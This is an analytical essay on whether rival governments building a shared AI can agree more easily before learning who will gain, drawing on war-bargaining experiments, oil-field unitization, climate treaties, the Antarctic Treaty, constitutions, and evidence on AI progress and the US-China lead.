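In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) used laboratory games to separate Fearon's two explanations for war, the commitment problem and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference. But Quek compared games with and without private information while power was shifting, so the second result may not hold when the balance of power is stable. If a coming shift already drives many pairs to fight, private information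 may not raise the rate of conflict much further.

Quek also examined Japan's decision to go to war in 1941. An American oil embargo was draining Japan's fuel reserves, so its leaders expected the country to grow weaker the longer they waited. Debs attributes the same war to uncertainty about strength and resolve. Because the war can fit both explanations, there is a limit to how much it adds to the experiments.

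In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had students play Fearon's model of preventive war for money. In each round, player A offers player B a share of a prize worth one point. If B refuses, each loses 0.2 points and a lottery determines who gets the whole prize from then on. A's chance of winning the lottery is 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent in every later one, and both players know this. After each round, a computer randomly determines whether the game continues.

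Tingley ran two versions of the game with 36 students each. Both had the same power shift, but the chance of another round was 30 percent in one and 70 percent in the other. By Fearon's formula, B should refuse every first offer in the 70 percent version, because B has so much to lose later. In the 30 percent version, A can avoid a fight by offering 73 percent of the first prize.

Each student played the game against every other student in the session, and then the whole series was repeated. In the first series, B refused about 55 percent of all offers in both versions. Among offers of at least 70 percent of the prize, though, B refused 43 percent in the longer game and 24 percent in the shorter one. The differences were larger in the second series:

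| First offers that A made | B refused, shorter game | B refused, longer game |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Half the prize or more | 45% | 61% |
| 70 percent of the prize or more | 35% | 61% |

The students' behavior matched the direction of the theory's prediction but not its size. The difference across all offers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), though it is much clearer among generous offers. B refused about half of all offers in a game where it should have had no reason to fight. This was partly because A offered too little, an average of 63 percent of the prize, but B also refused a third of the generous offers.

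Fighting also used up a smaller share of the points in the longer game. That game lasted 3.3 rounds on average and the shorter one 1.4, so the fixed loss of 0.2 points from fighting was about 6 percent of everything the players could expect to divide in the longer game and 14 percent in the shorter. Some students may have fought more for that reason alone. A third version, in which power stayed constant, would have shown how many did.

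Tingley set out to challenge the common view that people cooperate better when they expect to keep dealing with each other. A long relationship can help partners in a shared AI keep sharing modest gains, but it also gives a partner that expects to fall behind more reason to leave early.

Neither experiment tests shared ignorance, because the players knew which of them would grow stronger. A direct test could use Tingley's longer game, with a coin toss deciding whether A's later chance of winning is 70 or 10 percent. Half the pairs would see the result before the first offer and half after it. Fearon's model predicts that the uninformed pairs would settle, while the informed pairs would fight whenever A was about to grow stronger. If informed pairs fought no more than uninformed ones, the case for withholding forecasts from bargainers would be much weaker.

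### Oil fields before and after drilling

American oil companies have faced something closer to that test. An oil reservoir often extends beneath land leased by many companies. Because oil flows underground and belonged to whoever pumped it out, each company had a reason to drill quickly and drain the oil under its neighbours' land. This wasted money on extra wells and released the pressure that pushes oil to the surface, leaving much of it trapped.

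The solution is for all the companies to let one of them run the whole field and divide the profits. A trade journal estimated in the 1940s that doing this early could increase the oil recovered from some kinds of field two to five times. Yet Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, found that private negotiations generally failed, mainly because companies had different information about what their leases were worth. When companies failed to unite the Slaughter field in Texas, they split it into 28 separately run areas and drilled 427 wells along the boundaries, at a cost of about $156 million, just to stop oil from crossing.

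Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, compared three sets of rules on the joint operation of oil fields. On federal land, which includes most of Wyoming's oil land, the government encouraged companies to combine their leases before anyone had found oil. Oklahoma and Texas allowed joint operation only after companies had developed a field.

| | When companies could combine | Consent required | Output from jointly run fields, 1948 | Output from jointly run fields, 1975 |
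|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Before drilling | Majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63% (85% before 1951) | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

After adjusting for field size and depletion, they estimated that Wyoming's share was on average 58 percentage points higher than Texas's. But that estimate also includes the effects of other differences between the states. Federal leases were larger, so fewer companies had to agree. Companies that combined could keep their leases for longer and hold more land than the law otherwise allowed. The federal government also had a stronger motive to help, since it owned the land and collected royalties.

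Older fields on federal land provide a better comparison. Companies there had the same incentives to combine, but they had already drilled. Their negotiations dragged on and often collapsed, as they did in Texas and Oklahoma. Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, was discovered in 1917, but companies there did not combine until 1939. This is good evidence that timing mattered, although it comes from the files of particular fields, and old fields may have been unusual in other ways.

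### Known differences and private estimates

When companies drill, everyone learns that some leases are richer than others, but each company also gains private information about its own lease that the others can't check.

Private estimates clearly made agreement harder. Engineers can learn only about the rock around each well and have to guess what lies between wells. On the Prentice field in Texas, companies' estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. A company that believed its lease was better than the public figures suggested could wait for future production to confirm this. The others could not simply pay it to join, because every company had a reason to claim it had favourable secret information.

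Late in an oil field's life, estimates converge and companies agree more often. By then they know quite well who had the best land, so known inequality does not by itself prevent a deal. But much less oil is left to argue about, and the companies have already lost most of what joint operation could have saved them.

A publicly known advantage could also hinder agreement. Texas and Oklahoma set production quotas that favoured small companies, allowing them more wells and more oil per acre. A one-acre plot at Kilgore, Texas, had 27 wells. These companies knew that a formula based on acreage would end their advantage, and they refused to join an agreement unless they could keep it. They also lobbied against laws that would have forced them to join, and Texas passed no such law in the period studied. Libecap and Wiggins conclude that companies that block a private agreement also tend to block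 the law that would replace it.

The oil evidence therefore supports both mechanisms, but more of it concerns private estimates, because disputes over value repeatedly stalled negotiations. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, a laboratory study modelled on these negotiations, likewise found that imperfect information undermines agreement.

The early agreements on federal land provided less insurance than an equal split would have. Companies agreed in advance to share exploration costs and any oil revenue by acreage, but only leases in the proven area received revenue. A company whose land turned out to be dry got nothing. Partners in a shared AI might similarly find it easier to agree early to a formula for dividing gains than to equal gains for everyone.

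Once the oil companies signed, they could hardly tell who had gained. The operator closed some wells and used others to inject water or gas, which changed how the oil flowed. After that, nobody could work out which lease a barrel had come from or what each company would have earned alone, and the companies did not revise their shares. Partners in a shared AI could probably see much more clearly who had gained.

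### Climate treaties and learning who benefits

Economists have asked a similar question about climate treaties, which governments may join before or after learning how much they would gain from lower emissions. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, distinguishes uncertainty about the overall size of costs and benefits from uncertainty about how they are distributed among countries. An example with three countries, similar to an early model by Na and Shin (1998), shows why the distribution matters.

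Suppose each of three countries can cut its emissions by any amount q, at a cost of q²/2. Each unit that any of them cuts is worth 0.5 to the first country, 1 to the second and 1.5 to the third. A country acting alone cuts until another unit would cost it more than it gains, so the three cut by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 respectively. Treaty members count one another's benefits too, so if all three join, each cuts by 3.

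| Value of each unit cut | Country's payoff if all three join | Its payoff if it alone stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 5.63 |
| Total | 13.50 | 12.75 |

If the countries must decide whether to join before they learn how much each stands to gain, each expects 4.5 from joining and 4.25 from staying out, so all three join. If they learn first, the country with the least to gain stays out, because the treaty would require large cuts that do little for it. The other two can't sustain a treaty, because the middle country would get 2.38 with it and 2.5 without it. The three countries' total payoff then falls from 13.5 to 7.25.

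Side payments can keep the reluctant country in the treaty. The country with the most to gain is 3.38 better off in the full treaty than outside it, and it needs to pay the reluctant country only 2.63. In general, payments can hold a group together if its members' combined payoff is at least as large as the sum of what each would get by leaving. Here the combined payoff is 13.5, and the sum of what each would get by leaving is 12.75.

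Payments between countries can't always keep them in a treaty. If four countries each valued a unit of emissions cuts at 1, each would get 8 from a treaty that included them all and 9.5 by staying out while the others cut emissions. Each would therefore prefer to be the one outside, and none would gain enough from the treaty to pay the others to stay in.

Learning does no harm in the three-country example if the countries are uncertain only about the value they all place on a cut. If that value turns out to be b, each country gets 4.5b² whether it joins the other two or stays out. Learning b doesn't change a country's incentive to join, and it helps the members choose the right cuts. News about how serious climate change is can therefore have a different effect from news about whom it will hurt.

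Kolstad and the economist Alistair Ulph compared three possibilities: countries learn the benefits before joining, after joining but before deciding their cuts, or only after both. For most of the values they tried, countries did best on average when they learned last. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning*, explain when ignorance can help, but argue that these conditions are the exception. They also propose a way to remove the harm from learning, or even turn it into a benefit. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, reach a similar conclusion using a more realistic climate model with widely differing regions. When regions can make transfers to discourage free-riding, learning looks much better than in the simpler models.

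These results come from models, and the best-known experiment on climate uncertainty was about a different question. In Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, groups contributed money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When people knew how much their group had to contribute, they nearly always cooperated, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. When they didn't know the exact amount, cooperation collapsed. Everyone in a group had the same information, so ignorance can destroy cooperation even when everyone shares it equally. Partners in a shared AI might face this problem if they had to fund safety work without knowing how much would be enough.

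A country that stays out of a climate treaty still benefits from the lower emissions, whereas partners can deny a shared AI to anyone who doesn't join. A country that left would therefore lose more, and side payments could be smaller.

### Antarctica

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, when nobody knew what the land might be worth. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to do so.

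The signatories left ownership unsettled and agreed that nothing a country did while the treaty was in force would strengthen or weaken its claim. They also agreed to make no new claims, banned military bases, and gave each other the right to inspect any station at any time.

The treaty has no end date. Amendments ordinarily require unanimity, but from 1991, thirty years after the treaty came into force, any country with a vote in running it could call a review conference, which could propose amendments by majority. If a proposed amendment did not take effect within two years, any party could give notice and leave two years later. No country has called such a conference.

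The Antarctic Treaty's survival is little evidence of whether countries keep such bargains once one of them gains, because nobody has found minerals in Antarctica worth the cost of extracting. The treaty did not settle how to share any minerals. After years of negotiation, the parties adopted a convention on mining in 1988, still without knowing who would benefit. Australia and France rejected it the following year, mainly for environmental reasons, and it never came into force. In 1991 the parties signed a protocol that banned mining altogether. From 2048, any country with a vote may ask for a conference to review the protocol.

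So ignorance did not guarantee an agreement on how to share the gains, although it may have made them easier to give up. Partners building a shared AI want to use it, so a ban would defeat their purpose, but they could more easily copy the rule about claims. For example, they could agree in a charter that hosting a data centre or contributing more engineers gives no partner a stronger right to control the AI if they later disagree.

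### Constitutions and the balance of power

The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), his study of transitions to democracy, that rules tend to last longer if they are written when nobody knows which side is stronger. A side known to be stronger writes rules to suit itself, and they are likely to last only as long as its advantage. If the sides don't know which is stronger, each wants protection in case it loses, so they agree on checks and balances. These should survive changes in power because no side has to stay strong to be protected by them.

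Poland's 1921 constitution fits the theory. Opponents of the national leader Józef Piłsudski expected him to become president, so they made the presidency weak. He declined to run, and in 1926 he seized power in a coup.

Other constitutions don't fit the idea that agreements last longer when the parties are unsure who will hold power. France adopted its present constitution in 1958 to suit Charles de Gaulle, but it outlived him and survived the election of a parliament hostile to the president in 1986. American occupation officials drafted most of Japan's postwar constitution when they were clearly the stronger side. It came into force in 1947, and Japan did not amend it in the following 75 years. Germany's Weimar constitution had many protections for minorities and small parties, but lasted only 14 years before Hitler took power.

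Poland's agreement of April 1989 shows how uncertainty can help people sign a deal that does not last. The communist government and the opposition movement Solidarity agreed to hold a partly free election without knowing how popular either was. The communists and their allies reserved 65 percent of lower-house seats for themselves. In June, Solidarity won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 Senate seats, and by September it led the government.

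The deal would have been much harder to reach if the communists had known the result in advance. It did not last, because it assigned seats and offices according to a guess about each side's strength. But the change was peaceful, and most Poles would not call it a failure. If an agreement on a shared AI collapsed in the same way, the losing partner might have far less protection than the Polish communists had.

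A few hand-picked examples can't settle the question, particularly because historians judge in hindsight how uncertain people were. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton used a broader set of records, from 1789 onwards, to estimate that half of all constitutions last less than about 19 years. Constitutions lasted longer when more groups took part in writing them, when they were detailed and when they were reasonably easy to amend. These findings suggest that ignorance at the start is only one possible source of durability, though they don't directly test Przeworski's claim. If so, partners in a shared AI may gain as much from being able to adjust their charter as from signing it early.

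### How close each case comes to a shared AI

| Case | What it has in common with a shared AI | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Quek's and Tingley's games | Players may fight now because one will be stronger later | Shared ignorance about who will gain, large stakes, and any way to inspect or jointly control the source of power |
| Oil fields | Owners run one asset together, and may sign before or after they learn who has the most to gain | A danger that one owner will become too strong for the courts |
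| Climate treaty models | Governments can leave, and may learn who benefits before or after they join | The power to deny outsiders the benefits, and a shift in military power |
| Antarctic Treaty | Rival governments signed without knowing what the continent was worth, with inspections and a later review | A large gain that would test their promises |
| Constitutions | The winner may gain control of the state and could rewrite the rules | An easy way for the losers to leave, and a new technology that changes everyone's strength |

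Oil fields provide the best evidence that agreement is easier before anyone knows who will gain. They provide the least evidence about whether a winner would keep its word, because the companies could rely on courts to enforce their agreements. Constitutions are more informative about that, since a government that wins control of the army and courts may be able to ignore the rules. Some governments have obeyed constitutions written by people who expected someone else to win, while others have overthrown constitutions designed to protect everyone.

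## How well can anyone forecast who will gain from AI?

Oil companies that combined their leases before drilling had little idea whose land held the oil. Governments considering a shared AI today have more evidence about who will gain, because they can watch AI improve and compare one country's models with another's.

Anyone predicting who will gain from AI would need to forecast how capable it will become, who will lead in building it, and who will turn it into wealth and military strength. Nearly all the evidence comes from a race between separate laboratories. In a shared project, every partner would get the same model, so a lead in building AI would mainly affect what each partner could do if it left the project.

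Someone can be confident about who will lead in AI and still know little about who will gain from it. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that American companies will build the strongest AI. If there is a 20 percent chance that leading decides which country gains most, and otherwise each of two countries is equally likely to, America's chance of gaining most is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 58 percent. If there is instead an 80 percent chance that leading is decisive, America's chance rises to 82 percent. In the earlier example of preventive war, the declining side attacks when that chance exceeds about 72 percent, so it would attack only in the second case.

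### How capable AI will be

The research group Epoch AI tracks AI's abilities with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, because it says models tend to max out any one benchmark within one to three years. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The top score on the index has since risen by about 14 points a year. Other models improved by only about 6 points a year.

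Extending the slower trend from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 gives a top score of about 148 by November 2026. Extending the faster trend from the 137 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024 gives about 167. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that November, about half a year ahead of even the faster trend, according to Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. A straight-line forecast worked well for almost two years, but its slope would have been hard to predict from the scores before September 2024.

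*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months. At that pace, the longest would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours that month. The comparison is rough because METR used new and harder tasks for the later measurements.

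METR also estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. An online analysis from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already reported growth at that rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November.

People with good forecasting records have also badly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, about future risks and technologies. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across 38 questions on various risks, the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts about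 as accurate as the superforecasters.

Accurately forecasting an AI's test scores would not be enough to forecast who gains power. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A ten-point gain on an index might mean that a country has a slightly better office assistant or a new kind of weapon.

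### How far ahead American laboratories are

It has been easy to predict that American companies would lead in AI, but much harder to predict by how much. They built every model that topped Epoch AI's capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In April 2026 a Stanford report put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro the same month and judged it about eight months behind. These figures could both be right, because a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score when both models answer nearly every question on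 a test correctly.

The gap then seemed to narrow. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Analysts said the model could narrow the gap within weeks (Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). In October China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

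By December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth on Artificial Analysis's index, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), points out that Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, adding harder reasoning problems and real software engineering. The same model had ranked fourth on the old version of the index.

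| Date | Source | Models compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best from each country | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | Caixin Global, citing Stanford | Best from each country | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | ChinaTechNews, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | American and Chinese models | 6% |
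| July 2026 | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | Kimi K3 and the first American model to pass its score | A little over 4 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Top models from each country | About 3% |
| December 2026 | Qi, citing Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 points, or 28% of the leader's score |

Qi, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new tests probably revealed a gap that the old ones had hidden. He suspects the gap has widened because competition itself has changed, and not merely because of when companies release their models, since American laboratories may be starting to use AI to improve AI. They are also trying to stop rivals from copying their models' abilities through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. If he is right, the lead could keep growing, and past gaps would be a poor guide to future ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are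 under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a less dramatic forecast, in which the gap is up to nine months.

A general score can also hide a gap in the abilities that matter most for security. Kimi K3 did well overall, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it far below the newest leading models at hacking tasks.

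### What outsiders can't see

All these comparisons use models that companies have released or let others test. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The real lead therefore also depends on how long each country's laboratories wait before releasing a model. If Chinese models appear four months after equally good American ones, but American laboratories hold theirs back for six months and Chinese laboratories for two, the real American lead is eight months (4 + 6 − 2).

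The companies know their own delays, and their governments may know them too. A rival has to guess, so part of the uncertainty about the lead comes from private information. Outside evaluators can reduce this uncertainty a little. METR, for example, published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. But a government could hardly rely on a rival's secret laboratory to cooperate.

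According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. A partner that left a shared AI project could switch to one of these models at once if it had the computing power. As long as the gap stays small, that partner would lose less by leaving, and the others would gain less by shutting it out.

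### Who could turn a lead into power

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If strength comes from using good AI cheaply in every factory, a country with many competent labs might gain more than the country with the best model.

Military power is even harder to predict, but Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025) that AI may shift it less than people fear. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. To remove that protection, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

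An attacker launching a first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment, without ever having rehearsed it under real conditions. If there were 100 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 percent. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 percent would raise the chance of complete success to about 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. The opponent could make the task harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker had a nearly perfect missile shield, the opponent could instead smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country.

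Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of disaster. A nuclear-armed partner that gained little from a shared AI could therefore still protect what it valued most. It would have less reason to attack early, because it would lose less by waiting.

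This reassurance doesn't extend to everyone, since only two of the nine founders in Forethought's plan for an international project, the United States and Britain, have nuclear weapons. Fearon also accepts that AI might help a state seize disputed territory, and that being able to disable an enemy's communications when the enemy can't do the same could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while.

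Other writers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks and colleagues, have claimed that a country with sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence and gain a decisive strategic advantage, according to Patell and Guest. Such a country might design new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or manipulate politics abroad. A small early lead could also grow quickly if AI helped to build better AI. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, because the country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear.

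The two sides disagree mainly about whether an opponent would have time to respond. Fearon expects each new threat to provoke a countermeasure. This is plausible for nuclear forces, because a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. His argument is weaker if AI gives one country many new abilities within months. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he considers such powers fanciful.

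### Whether AI can improve the forecasts

AI systems are becoming good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares them with superforecasters on questions about real events. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. The Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 it could no longer distinguish several systems' accuracy from that of superforecasters.

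Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The human forecasts date from 2024. The forecasters worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams, and they rarely updated their answers. Some of the questions need little judgement, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

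ForecastBench also shows forecasters the prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it was mostly copying them. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none, including the superforecasters' median forecast, reliably beat the prices it was given. The result therefore doesn't show that people forecast better than AI. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, AI was close to the crowd's average forecast in accuracy in May 2026 but still far behind the professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

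These tests cover events that resolve fairly soon. Nobody has a track record of forecasting which country a shared AI will empower over the next ten years, and a system that starts from market prices would have no reliable price to use. Fearon doubts that any AI could say whether the United States and China will fight in 2028, because small, invisible events can change the outcome. An AI might give odds instead, but he points out that their quality would be hard to judge, since such a war is a unique event with no test data.

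Even so, parties can act on odds. AI may first improve forecasts of simpler things, such as how many drones a factory could make or how quickly a new model will spread through an economy. Those forecasts would already help a government judge whether it was about to fall behind. If everyone used the same public model, its forecasts might bring their views closer together. But a government with access to a better, unreleased model could make private forecasts without its partners knowing.

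### What leaders believe

Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in a 2025 essay that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how soon it will actually arrive or what it will do. A state might attack because it wrongly thought a rival was about to escape nuclear deterrence. So even if Fearon is right about the weapons, he could be wrong to feel reassured if governments don't believe him.

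Mueller notes that leaders who are afraid would attack only if they also decided that attacking was a good idea, given its likely results and risks. A defender can discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, or rewarding restraint, for instance by sharing technology. Threats work poorly against sabotage or cyberattacks that the attacker can deny. That could be a serious problem for a shared AI, since staff from every partner might have access to it.

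Burdette and Demelash think that war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The members of a successful joint project would hold a monopoly together. If the same reasoning applied to them as to states in a race, their most likely target might be an outsider that was catching up.

Rivals today come closest to shared ignorance on the question of how capable AI will become. They can see the same public scores, and the recent acceleration seems to have surprised forecasters on all sides, though companies know more about their own unreleased models. On the question of who is ahead, rivals both keep secrets and openly disagree. For example, Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026)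 contrasted that claim with the British and American government assessment. Moonshot was selling a product and the governments were competing with China, so public statements may not reveal what either side believes. Views also don't simply follow nationality, since Qi accepts that America has pulled ahead again.

The American and Chinese governments know least about who will gain power from AI, but they may not be equally unsure. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, because they expect China to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company. American leaders could expect to gain because their companies are ahead. The two governments could therefore agree on all of an AI's test scores and still disagree about who will gain from it.
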